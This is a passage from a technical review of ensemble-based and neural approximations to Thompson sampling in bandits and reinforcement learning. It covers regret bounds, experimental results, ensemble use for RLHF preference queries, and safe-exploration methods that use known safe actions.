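With fixed arms, however, the network's ability to generalise affects the bound only temporarily, because the theorem requires H to be invertible and the formula for d̃ then implies that d̃ approaches K as T grows. An agent that ran ordinary Thompson sampling and treated the 50 arms as unrelated would have regret of order √(KT ln T), or about 2,100 over 10,000 rounds. Ignoring constants and further logarithms, the neural bound is lower than this only if d̃ is below about 8.

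The required noise also depends on how similar the arms are. All networks in Neural-ES start from the same weights, so without noise they would all make the same predictions. The warm-up gives each network a separate noise term for every arm, but the spread of the predictions is still too small at first. Suppose λ = 1 and an arm's gradient has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. After n pulls, the noise contributes a variance proportional to n/(n + 1)², while the squared width is 1/(n + 1). After one pull, the variance is therefore half of what it should be.

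Sun and colleagues compensate by multiplying the noise by √((λ + ρ)/ρ), where ρ measures how well one pull of each arm covers the space spanned by the gradients. For the two arms with an inner product of 0.99, ρ is about 0.01, so the noise has to be ten times as strong. Similar arms therefore lower d̃ but require more noise, which raises the regret bound. The stated rate omits this effect because it treats ρ as a constant.

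### How Neural-ES performed

The main neural experiments used 50 arms with 20 features, 10,000 rounds and reward noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean reward falls with the distance from a hidden point in one problem and is a quadratic function of the features in the other. Neural-ES used ten networks with three layers of width 20. The table gives average total regret over 50 runs.

| Algorithm | Distance problem | Quadratic problem |
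|---|---|---|
| Neural-ES | 627 | 1,050 |
| Neural Thompson sampling | 926 | 1,152 |
| NeuFastCB | 1,088 | 1,122 |
| NeuSquareCB | 1,103 | 1,116 |
| EE-Net | 1,199 | 1,212 |
| Neural upper confidence bound | 1,270 | 1,174 |

NeuFastCB and NeuSquareCB randomise the choice of arm directly, and EE-Net trains additional networks to guide exploration. Neural-ES had a clear advantage on the distance problem and a small one on the quadratic problem.

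Larger ensembles reduced regret only slightly. On the quadratic problem, going from 10 to 10,000 networks lowered average regret by about 5%, from 1,075 to 1,018. This is about the same as the variation between batches of runs, since the average for Neural-ES ranges from 1,021 to 1,075 across tables for the same problem. For logistic rewards, GLM-ES kept 25 models as the number of arms rose from 500 to 10,000. Its regret rose from 403 to 557, while the best competitor's rose from 448 to 633, so its advantage did not shrink.

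Sun and colleagues also turned four standard classification datasets (Shuttle, Mushroom, Adult and Covertype) into bandits with two or seven arms. Over ten runs, Neural-ES had similar or lower regret than the other neural methods tested. Each round uses a new example, so the theorem for fixed arms doesn't cover these problems.

In the runtime comparison, Neural-ES chose arms much faster than neural Thompson sampling and the neural upper confidence bound method, because it doesn't compute an uncertainty estimate for each arm. It also updated its models considerably faster than the method that redraws all noise every round. But its networks trained in parallel, so the comparison doesn't measure total computation. Storing the noise avoids redrawing it, but each network's loss still covers all past data, and a gradient step on those data usually takes more computation than the draws.

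### The distance between the theorem and the networks tested

The next table applies the neural theorem's conditions to the main experiment, with λ = 1, a failure probability of 1/T and unspecified constants set to 1.

| | Theorem | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | about 1.4 million | 10 |
| Width of each layer | more than 10⁶³ | 20 |
| Standard deviation of the added noise | at least 1.7 | 0.1 |
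| Gradient steps per update | about 430,000 | 100 |

The noise figure assumes an effective dimension d̃ of only 1. With d̃ = 35, the value for 50 unrelated arms, the figure would be at least 8. Noise of 0.1 made the agent close to greedy, as in the linear experiment above. In a sensitivity test with logistic rewards, Sun and colleagues found that even weaker noise left the agent stuck on poor arms.

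The width condition comes from the linear approximation, whose error adds to the regret in every round. The total error stays small only if the error per round is below about 1/T. With fixed λ, the proof therefore needs a width that grows like T¹³. Other neural bandit proofs have similar conditions, including a term of order T¹⁶ in *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025). Sun and colleagues call their condition highly conservative and report that widening the networks beyond 20 brought little improvement.

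The network widths known to be sufficient are enormous even outside the bandit setting. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that gradient descent in continuous time fits a fixed dataset while the network stays close to linear. For two-layer networks with smooth activations, the theorem requires at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ neurons for 16 data points and 10¹⁶ for 32. It does not cover the piecewise linear activation used in Neural-ES.

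These figures are sufficient conditions, so narrower networks might still behave linearly. Wenger and colleagues tested this by measuring how much the gradients change when the weights move as far as the theory allows. For a shallow network with 16 data points, the change exceeded the permitted limit even at a width of ten million. For an image-recognition network, the change was many orders of magnitude too large and grew with the amount of data. This growth is a particular concern for a bandit agent, which collects data every round. Wenger and colleagues also examined neural bandits and concluded that kernel theory does not explain why such methods work at practical sizes, though they did not claim that the methods perform badly.

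When the gradients change, the network learns new features, and H and d̃, which are computed from the starting weights, no longer describe what it has learned. Learning new features can help the agent, for example if the network learns that only two of its 20 inputs matter. It can also make the agent overconfident if all members learn to ignore the same useful input. Neither case can occur in the theorem's setting, where the features are fixed.

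Incomplete training creates a separate error. The theorem's step size shrinks like 1/T, which is why training needs so many steps to bring each network close to the minimum of its loss. The experiments used a far larger step size and stopped after 100 steps. Stopping early can leave a network near its starting weights, and because all members of Neural-ES share those weights, it could also make the members more alike.

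Theory for wide networks also casts doubt on a common reason for using ensembles, that averaging several models improves predictions. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* that, for models with fixed random features and more parameters than data points, averaging infinitely many models gives the same predictions as a single infinitely wide one. Neural-ES doesn't depend on averaging, because it acts on one network at a time and needs the networks' predictions to differ.

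### Mixing directions instead of picking a model

Ensemble++ stores one estimate θ̂_t and a matrix A_t with M columns, which represent M directions of random error. Li, Xu and colleagues introduced it in *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++*. With linear rewards and noise of variance 1, each round works as follows:

1. The agent draws M standard Gaussian weights ζ_t and forms θ̃_t = θ̂_t + A_tζ_t.
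2. It takes the best action x_t under θ̃_t and observes the reward.
3. It updates θ̂_t by ridge regression.
4. It draws a random vector z_t of length 1 with M entries and sets A_{t+1} = V_{t+1}⁻¹(V_tA_t + x_tz_tᵀ).

The covariance of a draw is A_tA_tᵀ, and the exact posterior covariance is V_t⁻¹. Li and colleagues proved that, with M of order d log T, the two satisfy

½V_t⁻¹ ≼ A_tA_tᵀ ≼ (3/2)V_t⁻¹

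in all rounds at once with high probability. The symbol ≼ means that the variance on the left is no larger in any direction. The standard deviation of a draw is therefore between 0.71 and 1.22 times the correct value in every direction, even though past draws influenced the data. As with exact Thompson sampling, a worst-case guarantee also requires widened draws.

Fresh weights make large deviations possible even with few directions. Suppose M = 2 and the two columns contribute 0.8 and −0.6 for some action, so the variance is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. If the agent picked one column with a random sign and rescaled it to keep this variance, the deviation could only be ±1.13 or ±0.85 and would never exceed 1.2. With Gaussian weights, the deviation is standard normal and exceeds 1.2 about 11% of the time.

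Regret is of order d^{3/2}√T for infinite action sets and d√(T log K) for K arms, up to logarithmic factors in T. The action set may change from round to round. The better rate for finite sets comes from the fresh weights ζ_t, as it does from fresh draws in Thompson sampling.

In an experiment with 50 dimensions and 10,000 arms, Ensemble++ with M = 8 directions nearly matched Thompson sampling. The covariance guarantee cannot explain this result. With the constants in the proof, it would require about 300,000 directions for 10,000 rounds. Whatever the constants, a matrix with eight columns gives no variation in at least 42 of the 50 dimensions, which violates the lower bound. The experiment shows that good performance on randomly placed arms doesn't require the whole covariance to be accurate.

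The neural version replaces x with features from a shared network and trains the features, the estimate and the M directions together. It takes a fixed number of gradient steps per round on a limited buffer of recent data, so the computation per round stays constant. This version has no regret bound. The covariance proof relies on fixed features and an exact update that includes all past data, and Li and colleagues leave neural bounds to future work.

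The experiments with the neural version of Ensemble++ used quadratic rewards, simulated neural rewards, the Shuttle dataset and a content-moderation task built on the language model GPT-2. In the moderation task, the reward for publishing a post is 1 if it is acceptable and −0.5 if it is hate speech, while the reward for blocking it is always 0.5. Publishing therefore has the higher expected reward only if the post is acceptable with probability above two thirds, and the agent learns nothing from blocking a post. Ensemble++ did about 5% better on this task than Ensemble+, an earlier neural ensemble method. On the other tasks, it had lower regret than Ensemble+ and a greedy agent.

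### A guarantee without the linear approximation

Oliveira's *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* defines a kernel on the space of weights to bound the prediction errors of a smooth nonlinear model without assuming that its weights barely change.

Let f(x) be the true mean reward, x* the best action and g_t the trained model that the agent uses to choose x_t. Because x_t is best under g_t,

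f(x*) − f(x_t) ≤ [f(x*) − g_t(x*)] + [g_t(x_t) − f(x_t)].

The first bracket is the error at the best action, which the agent may never try. The second is the error at the chosen action, which the agent reduces by collecting data. Suppose the chosen action has reward 0.5 and the model predicts 0.5, while the best action has reward 0.6 and the model predicts 0.4. The error at the chosen action is zero, but the agent loses 0.1 every round. The argument that removes the shortfall from the Bayesian regret of exact Thompson sampling does not apply to an approximate sampler, so a regret proof for such a sampler must control both errors.

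Oliveira's agent draws new starting weights every round and trains the model with a penalty λ_t for moving away from the starting function. If the starting function lies within about 1/√λ_t of the true function, the penalty keeps the trained model close enough to the truth that the agent chooses x*. The probability of such a start is at least of order λ_t^{−k/2}, where k measures how rare good starts are and can be as large as the number of weights. If λ_t grows slightly faster than log t, the agent keeps returning to x*, and the error there shrinks.

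The resulting regret bound is of order √T times a power of log T that increases with k. For k = 10 and a million rounds, the logarithmic factor is about 25,000, so the bound exceeds T. The theorem also assumes finitely many actions, a unique best action, a model that can represent the true rewards exactly, and training that reaches the minimum of the loss.

In a demonstration with 41 actions and 300 rounds, the model had the same form as the network that generated the rewards. The agent repeatedly returned to the best action in most of the ten runs, but rarely or never tried it in some. The proof depends on drawing a new starting point in every round. An ensemble that stores m starting points has only m chances to include a good one, so the theorem does not extend to it directly.

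## How neural ensembles explore in practice

Neural ensembles with ten to a hundred members often explore well in experiments, although no regret theorem covers them. In the designs that succeed on the hardest tests, the agent usually follows one sampled plan for a whole episode, and a random prior keeps the possible plans different where the agent has no data.

### One plan for a whole episode

Many of the tests come from reinforcement learning. One simple but difficult test is a chain of N steps, where the agent chooses left or right at each step and gets a reward only if it goes right every time. An agent that acts uniformly at random reaches the reward with probability 2^{−N}, so its first reward takes about a million episodes on average when N = 20 and about 10^15 when N = 50.

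Suppose an agent on a 20-step chain has ten models. Nine predict the same value for left and right, so the agent moves at random when it follows one of them. The tenth predicts a reward at the right end. If the agent picks a model at random at the start of each episode and follows it throughout, it reaches that end about once in ten episodes. If it picks a new model at every step, it goes right with probability 0.55 each time and reaches the end about once in 156,000 episodes.

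DeepSea, a standard benchmark for this problem, is an N × N grid. The agent moves down one row per step, to the left or right, and finds the reward only if it always goes right. *Q-Star Meets Scalable Posterior Sampling* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a good agent learns to go right from one more cell on the diagonal in each episode, so it needs a number of episodes proportional to N.

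### Bootstrapped heads and random priors

Bootstrapped DQN, from 2016, was an early neural ensemble design. It builds on the Q-network, which predicts the total future reward of each action. According to *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), several output heads share convolutional layers and learn from resampled data. The agent picks one head per episode and follows it throughout.

Resampling does not help much when rewards are rare. Until the agent first finds a reward, its data contain only zero rewards, and so does every resample. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) explains that the heads' predictions then tend to agree even for states the agent has never visited, so no head gives the agent a reason to go there.

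Randomised prior functions, introduced in 2018, keep the ensemble members different. Member k predicts f_k(x) + p_k(x), where p_k is a random network with fixed weights, and training adjusts only f_k. Suppose p_k is 0.5 at a state the agent has often visited without reward and 0.8 at the unexplored end of a chain. Training moves f_k towards −0.5 at the visited state, which cancels the prior there. If f_k stays near zero at the far end, the member still predicts about 0.8 there, and an agent following it heads for that end. If the agent finds no reward there, training cancels that prediction too.

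Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with adding a bonus to the reward for unfamiliar experiences. The agent learns about such a bonus only after visiting a state, so the bonus encourages return visits but not first visits. They also find Bootstrapped DQN cumbersome, because the user must replace the learning algorithm with an ensemble and decide how often to switch members.

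Their alternative keeps one main network and trains a separate ensemble to reproduce fixed random value functions. The agent adds the ensemble's largest error to the predicted value of each action, so a large error in one member is enough to make an action attractive. The method outperformed Bootstrapped DQN on several classic exploration problems. It resembles the variant of linear ensemble sampling in which the agent acts on the highest prediction across all models, though it isn't Thompson sampling.

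Vashishtha's method uses only one network. Around each episode boundary, the agent gives random weights to its past transitions, adds invented transitions drawn from a prior, and retrains the network on the mixture. The agent then follows the sampled value function for the whole episode. After n observations, the invented transitions have an average total weight of (α + 1)/(α + 1 + n), where α is the strength of the prior. With α = 1 and n = 98 this is 2%, but in unvisited regions the invented transitions are the only data. The method solved DeepSea up to N = 50, and the experience it needed grew roughly as N^{1.45}.

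This approach draws a new plan each time instead of choosing among m stored ones, but it has to retrain the network for every new plan. Training starts from the previous weights, so if it stops early, successive plans may be too similar.

### Random indices and HyperAgent

An epistemic neural network takes a random index z as a second input, so its prediction f(x, z) depends on z. An ordinary ensemble is the special case where z selects a member. In *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2023) drew one index per episode and had the agent act greedily on the resulting function.

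One favoured design is the epinet, a small network attached to a large one. It takes a random input z and features from the large network, and outputs a correction to the large network's prediction. Part of that correction is a fixed random prior. Because z is Gaussian, the agent isn't limited to the m functions stored in an ensemble. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024) applies the epinet to approximate Thompson sampling in a recommendation system.

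In HyperAgent, a still simpler method by Li and colleagues, only the last layer depends on the random index, through a matrix with M columns, much as in Ensemble++. The agent draws a separate index for each state and keeps all of them for the episode. Its actions stay coordinated because the value of each action includes the sampled values of the states it leads to. Suppose the draw adds 1.3 to the value of the unexplored last step of a chain and almost nothing elsewhere. Without discounting, every earlier step toward the end is then also worth about 1.3, so the agent heads there.

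Li and colleagues proved a regret bound for the tabular case, in which each pair of state and action has its own parameters. With S states per step, A actions, H steps per episode and K episodes, Bayesian regret is of order

H²√(SAK)

up to logarithmic factors, and M only has to be of order log(SAHK). M can be this small because the proof needs the variance of the noise to be roughly right for each state and action separately. The proof for Ensemble++ has to control the variance in every direction, which is why it needs d log T.

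The theorem also requires the initial value of every action to be at least H, the maximum total reward in an episode if each reward is at most 1. Such high initial values encourage exploration even without random draws. The bound's constants are also so large that, for a 20 × 20 DeepSea grid, it falls below a loss of H per episode only after about 260 billion episodes.

The neural version, which the theorem doesn't cover, did far better than that. It solved DeepSea grids up to 120 × 120, and the number of episodes it needed grew linearly with N. None of the other methods tested achieved this.

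Results on Atari games are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues tested agents on 26 games with two million interactions, using a score where 1 is human performance. A standard Q-network scored 0.13. The same algorithm with HyperAgent's settings and network, but without the random index, scored 0.70, and the full HyperAgent scored 1.22. The settings and network therefore contributed about as much as the exploration method, so comparing separately tuned agents may be a poor way to measure how well they explore.

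### Why accurate separate predictions are not enough

A marginal prediction concerns one input, while a joint prediction concerns several inputs together. Thompson sampling compares all actions under the same posterior draw, so its choices depend on how the predictions for different actions vary together.

Suppose an agent believes that action A has a mean reward of 0.5 and action B a mean reward of 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how often a Gaussian draw favours B at different correlations between the two beliefs. The marginal predictions are the same in every row.

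| Correlation | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance that a draw favours B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 1.95 | 40% |
| 0 | 1.41 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 13% |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.02% |

If the correct correlation is 0 but the ensemble's is 0.99, the agent tries B about once in 4,900 rounds instead of about once in three. This can happen if the members differ mainly by an offset that shifts all of a member's predictions equally. Each prediction then looks very uncertain, but almost all members give the same action the highest prediction. If the correct correlation is 0.99 but the ensemble's is 0, the agent tries B far too often.

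Joint predictions also show whether uncertainty comes from noise or from lack of knowledge. Osband and colleagues describe a bandit in which all actions but one give a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability on each pull. The last action either always gives 1 or always gives 0, and the two cases are equally likely. Before any data arrive, every action has a 50% chance of a reward, so the predictions for a single pull are identical. The predictions for two pulls differ, because the last action always gives the same result twice, while any other action does so only half the time.

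Exact Thompson sampling tries the last action within about two rounds on average, because that action always gives a reward of 1 in half of the draws. An agent that uses only marginal predictions cannot distinguish the last action from the others. With 1,000 actions, the agent would have to try about 500 on average to find it.

Osband and colleagues tested this idea on a bandit with 1,000 actions whose rewards came from a random neural network. They ran six kinds of agents for 50,000 steps, with 30 random seeds. An agent's performance on the bandit had a correlation of 0.73 with the quality of its joint predictions on separate test problems, and −0.01 with the quality of its marginal predictions. The epinet had the lowest regret and needed far less computation than large ensembles.

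The correlation of 0.73 is weaker evidence than the number of runs suggests, because the runs come from only six designs. The epinet also had an advantage rarely available in practice, since its prior networks came from the same distribution as the network that generated the rewards.

### What priors and bootstrapping add

*Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of making the members of an ensemble differ: random starting weights alone, starting weights with prior functions, and both with bootstrapping. In linear regression, random starting weights alone fail because the loss has a single minimum, so every member ends up with the same parameters. Combining priors with suitably scaled noise on the data, as Lu and Van Roy's algorithm does, avoids this.

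Priors alone are not always enough, even when well tuned. Let γ_i be the average signal-to-noise ratio in direction i, and γ̄ the mean of these ratios over the d directions. Dwaracherla and colleagues proved that after T observations, an unbiased ensemble with priors but no bootstrapping has an average KL divergence from the posterior of at least

½ Σ_{i=1}^{d} ln[(1 + Tγ̄)/(1 + Tγ_i)].

For two directions with ratios of 1.9 and 0.1, this lower bound approaches 0.83 as the data accumulate, so the error doesn't go to zero. If all the ratios are equal, the bound is zero, and a well-tuned prior can be enough.

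Neural networks showed a similar pattern. On synthetic classification problems with 100 input dimensions, all three ensembles had about the same marginal accuracy as a single network, but priors greatly improved the joint predictions. Bootstrapping added nothing when the researchers tuned the settings for each problem separately, but it helped when they used the same settings for all problems, or when they flipped a quarter of one class's training labels, which made the noise uneven.

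On CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes, priors again improved joint predictions, and they helped more with 100 members than with 10. Bootstrapping, with each of ten members trained on a random half of the data, made the predictions worse. When the researchers corrupted a quarter of the labels in five of the classes, priors made little difference, but bootstrapping with 75% or 90% of the data per member improved joint predictions.

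Dwaracherla and colleagues also ran a small linear bandit with four actions and uneven noise, using infinitely large ensembles to rule out any effect of ensemble size. Regret was highest when ensemble members differed only in their starting weights, lower with priors, and lowest with both priors and bootstrapping.

Priors determined which agents succeeded on the harder reinforcement learning tasks. Osband and colleagues found that only the epinet and the ensemble with priors consistently solved large DeepSea grids. An ensemble that relied on random starting weights did about as well as a single network.

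### Learning from human preferences

Developers of language models can also use ensembles to choose which questions to ask people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used a reward model with ten small networks, all reading the same frozen features of a language model. For each prompt, the agent did the following:

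1. It generated 100 candidate responses.
2. It drew one of the ten networks and took the response that this network rated highest.
3. It drew networks again until one preferred a different response, and took that response as the second. After 30 failed attempts, it picked the second response at random.
4. It asked for a comparison of the two responses.

This method, double Thompson sampling, needed about 3,000 comparisons to match the quality that random pairs reached after 30,000. A method that chose the pair with the most uncertain outcome did well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept selecting responses already known to be poor. The ensemble's marginal predictions were about as good as those of a single reward model, but its joint predictions were much better.

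For example, on one prompt, the simulated rater preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time. At times during training, double Thompson sampling wrongly predicted that the rater would prefer the second, but its range of uncertainty still included the right answer, and its prediction eventually became correct. The best agent without uncertainty estimates still predicted the wrong preference after 40,000 comparisons.

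These experiments measured the quality of the final responses, not regret during learning. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) distinguishes between learning from users, who should be spared poor responses, and learning from paid annotators, who can safely be shown them. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) proves a √T regret bound for learning from human comparisons, but the bound applies to draws from the exact posterior, so it doesn't cover these ensembles.

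In a larger experiment, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, 2026) attached 100 trained networks, each paired with a fixed random prior, to a nine-billion-parameter reward model. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their method matched standard offline training with 200,000. They project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but this is an extrapolation from the fitted curves.

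The ensemble accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The method also updates the language model continuously, which improved on offline training even without an ensemble. The agent picks, from 16 responses, the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across the ensemble. This is not Thompson sampling, and this type of rule did worse in the long run in the 2024 study. Continuous updating may have made the rule more effective by steadily improving the responses it chooses from, but the experiment did not test this. In both studies, a larger language model simulated the human choices, so the savings with real raters could differ.

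### Why a few members can be enough

Evidence on ensemble size is mixed. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) compares ensembles of 2, 4, 8 and 16 networks on four Atari games. Larger ensembles mostly performed better, although the trend was less regular on Breakout. In linear bandits, *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* measures how many directions its method needs to bring its per-round regret within 0.02 of Thompson sampling's. The required number grew linearly with the dimension and hardly depended on the number of actions, as the theory predicts.

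The ten-member reward model worked well although its input features probably had far more than ten dimensions. Several explanations are possible.

The simplest explanation is that the task required little deliberate exploration. New prompts and randomly generated responses provide variety even if the agent acts greedily. That variety cannot explain the whole advantage of double Thompson sampling, because the agents without uncertainty estimates had it too. It explains even less on DeepSea, where ensembles without priors fail.

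Another possibility is that only a few directions in the features affect which action is best, so ten members might be enough.

An ensemble may also improve performance by helping the agent learn rather than explore. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* attributes its gains from larger ensembles to more stable learning. One could separate the two effects by training the same ensemble but having the agent act on the members' average prediction. If performance stayed the same, differences between the members would not be causing the improvement.

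Continued training may also affect exploration. In the linear theory, each member keeps its old noise, but neural members keep changing as they train on random batches and recent data. These changes could work like occasional redraws and let a small ensemble try more plans than it has members. They could also make the members more alike, so it isn't clear that they help.

Published comparisons may favour the researchers' own methods. Osband and colleagues found that their epinet had the lowest regret on their neural bandit. On the quadratic bandit in *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++*, the epinet's regret appeared to grow linearly, while Ensemble++'s regret levelled off. The tests use different rewards and training settings, so neither result shows how many ensemble members a new problem would need.

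## What the results imply for safe exploration

Regret adds up ordinary losses across rounds, but safety often concerns harm that no later reward can undo, so an agent with low regret can still be unsafe. Suppose an agent takes a hazardous action in √T of T rounds, with a 1% chance of irreparable harm each time. The share of rounds in which it takes that action goes to zero as T grows. But in 10,000 rounds it takes the action 100 times and avoids harm with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. In a million rounds, that probability is about 0.004%.

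Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that aiming for sublinear regret implicitly assumes catastrophe is impossible. They set a stricter goal, which requires the total probability of catastrophe over the run to approach that of a trusted supervisor.

Exact posterior sampling does not meet this goal either. Suppose a risky action has a 99% posterior probability of earning 0.1 more than a safe one and a 1% probability of earning 1,000 less. Its expected value is about 9.9 lower, but Thompson sampling takes it 99% of the time, because it picks the action that is best under a single posterior draw and ignores how much worse that action could be under other draws.

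### Small sampling errors over many rounds

Three calculations show how the earlier results bear on safety. They are inferences from the theorems, not results that the papers state.

The first uses the over-exploring construction of Phan and colleagues, which keeps KL(Π_t, Q_t) within a tolerance ε. In every round, whatever has happened before, the agent picks the better arm with probability at most e^{−ε}. The probability that it never takes the bad action in T rounds is therefore at most

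(e^{−ε})^T = e^{−εT}.

If sampling error makes the agent take a bad action with probability ε = 0.001 in each round, the probability that it never takes that action is about 37% after 1,000 rounds and 0.005% after 10,000. If the action is catastrophic, the error is therefore fatal with probability 63% within 1,000 rounds. If the action is only worse by 0.1, the same error adds about 0.1 to the expected regret over those rounds, which is too little to detect in an experiment.

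To keep the chance of ever taking the action below 1% in this construction, ε has to be below about 0.01/T, or 0.00001 for 1,000 rounds. If the error varies by round, the sum of the errors has to stay small, so even an error that shrinks over time may not be safe enough. In the reinforcement learning analysis of Jorge and colleagues, an error of 1/l in episode l was small enough to preserve the √L regret rate. But these errors add up to about 7.5 over 1,000 episodes, so the same construction would avoid the bad action with probability at most e^{−7.5}, or about 0.06%.

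The two-sided condition of Huang and colleagues also allows rare events to be drawn far more often than under the exact posterior. With α₂ = −1 and ε = 1, an event with a posterior probability of one in a million can occur in up to 0.14% of draws. At that rate, it would occur at least once in 1,000 rounds with probability 76%.

### Random actions eventually include the fatal one

Forced exploration restores learning by making sure that the agent keeps trying every action. If it takes a uniformly random action with probability u_t and there are K actions, the chance that it never picks a particular one at random in T rounds is

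(1 − u_1/K)(1 − u_2/K) ⋯ (1 − u_T/K) ≤ exp(−(u_1 + … + u_T)/K).

The theorem has the algorithm choose uniformly at random with probability u_t in round t, and it requires the sum of the u_t to be infinite. The chance that these random choices never include a fatal action therefore goes to zero. With two actions, one of them fatal, and u_t = 1/t, that chance is about 6% after 100 rounds and 0.6% after 10,000. A fatal action ends the run the first time it is taken, but the regret bound counts the random choices as a few ordinary losses.

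With a schedule that has a finite sum, the agent might never take the action at random, but the schedule would no longer guarantee that the posterior settles on the best arm. The condition for learning therefore conflicts with the condition for safety. The designer could restrict the random actions to a list of safe ones, but the agent would then learn about the other actions only if the rewards or harms of different actions are related, as they are in a linear model.

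### Hazards that no ensemble member represents

The third calculation concerns ensemble size. Suppose an action is hazardous with posterior probability 1% and the ensemble members are independent posterior draws. The probability that none of m members represents the hazard is 0.99^m, which is about 90% for ten members. The ensemble needs 299 members to bring this probability below 5%, or 2,995 if the hazard has a posterior probability of 0.1%. If the agent never redraws the members, an ensemble that misses the hazard will keep missing it until relevant data arrive, which may happen only when the harm occurs.

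Regret proofs require much less than safe exploration does. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* shows that a tenth of the members stay above a threshold that 48% of standard normal draws exceed, whereas a 1% hazard lies 2.3 standard deviations from the mean. The paper's bound for a single direction extends to higher thresholds, but the number of members required grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the share that has to exceed the threshold. Lowering p from 10% to 0.5% therefore takes about 20 times as many members.

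Even if one of ten members represents the hazard, ensemble sampling follows one of the other nine in 90% of rounds. A cautious agent would have to consult all the members before acting.

### Where the missing information can come from

A better sampler cannot make exploration safe on its own. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing indicates which is which, so any agent has to guess, however accurate its posterior.

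One reply to the three calculations is that safety doesn't have to come from sampling. The designer can give the agent the safety constraint, a safe action to fall back on, measurements of harm, or a supervisor. Thompson sampling then only has to find good actions among those still allowed.

### Thompson sampling with a known safe action

Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, add a constraint to the linear bandit. Each action x causes harm xᵀμ*, which must not exceed a known limit C > 0. The agent doesn't know μ*, but after each action it receives a noisy measurement of the harm. In each round it does the following:

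1. It estimates μ* by ridge regression and forms a confidence ellipsoid around the estimate μ̂_t.
2. It keeps only the actions that are safe for every parameter in the ellipsoid, meaning that xᵀμ̂_t + β_t w_t(x) ≤ C.
3. It draws a reward parameter as in ordinary Thompson sampling and takes the best of the remaining actions.

The random draw never determines whether an action is safe. For example, suppose a doctor can give a dose x between 0 and 1, with a side effect of μx that must stay below 0.5. Her estimate of μ is 0.6, with a possible error of 0.4, so she considers only doses up to 0.5/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.5. Measurements at those doses reduce the possible error to 0.1, which raises the limit to 0.5/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.71. She can learn about larger doses before giving them because the side effect is proportional to the dose. If it instead appeared suddenly above a dose of 0.6, measurements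 at smaller doses would not reveal this.

With high probability, every action the agent takes is safe, and regret is still of order d^{3/2}√T up to logarithmic factors. The best safe action may lie outside the set that the agent currently allows, so the draws have to be wider to stay optimistic. If actions and parameters have length at most 1, the noise must exceed 1 + 2/C instead of 1 with constant probability, which is 3 for C = 1 and 21 for C = 0.1. The method also needs a convex action set that includes the zero action, which is always safe.

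A later method samples the constraints as well. In S-COLTS, which Gangrade and Saligrama (2025) introduced in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, the agent draws a reward parameter and constraint parameters and finds the best action b_t under the draw. This action may be unsafe, so the agent moves it towards a known safe action a_safe:

a_t = (1 − ρ_t)a_safe + ρ_t b_t.

The algorithm chooses the largest ρ_t between 0 and 1 for which a confidence bound still certifies a_t as safe. Sampling the constraints simplifies the optimisation in the first step, but the final check again uses a confidence bound rather than the sampled constraints.

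Gangrade and Saligrama add one random vector to the reward estimate and subtract the same vector from every constraint estimate. With constant probability, this makes the best safe action look both permissible and at least as good as it really is. If each constraint had its own independent noise, each would have a separate chance of wrongly excluding that action.

S-COLTS has no violations with high probability, and its regret is of order

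(1 + Δ/Γ) · d^{3/2}√T,

where Δ is the reward lost by playing the safe action and Γ is that action's distance from the nearest constraint limit. With Δ = 0.5, the factor is 2 if Γ = 0.5 and 11 if Γ = 0.05. A safe action close to the limit leaves little room to explore.

These guarantees cover all rounds at once, so the user sets the total probability δ of any violation. A much smaller δ requires only a slightly wider confidence set. With noise of standard deviation 1, d = 10, λ = 1 and 10,000 rounds, lowering δ from 1% to one in a million widens the usual confidence radius by about 10%. The actual risk may be larger than δ if the linear model is wrong.

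Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, also start from a known safe arm, and they define safety as keeping the expected reward above a threshold. Their algorithm gradually enlarges the safe set by mixing safe arms with exploratory ones, and it achieves expected regret of order √T log T.

Without a known safe action, the guarantees are weaker. Two other versions of Gangrade and Saligrama's method allow total violations of order d^{3/2}√T. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that must first find a safe policy. With high probability, every policy after this estimation phase is safe, but violations can occur during it. These violations may be acceptable if they briefly overheat a machine, but not if they are fatal.

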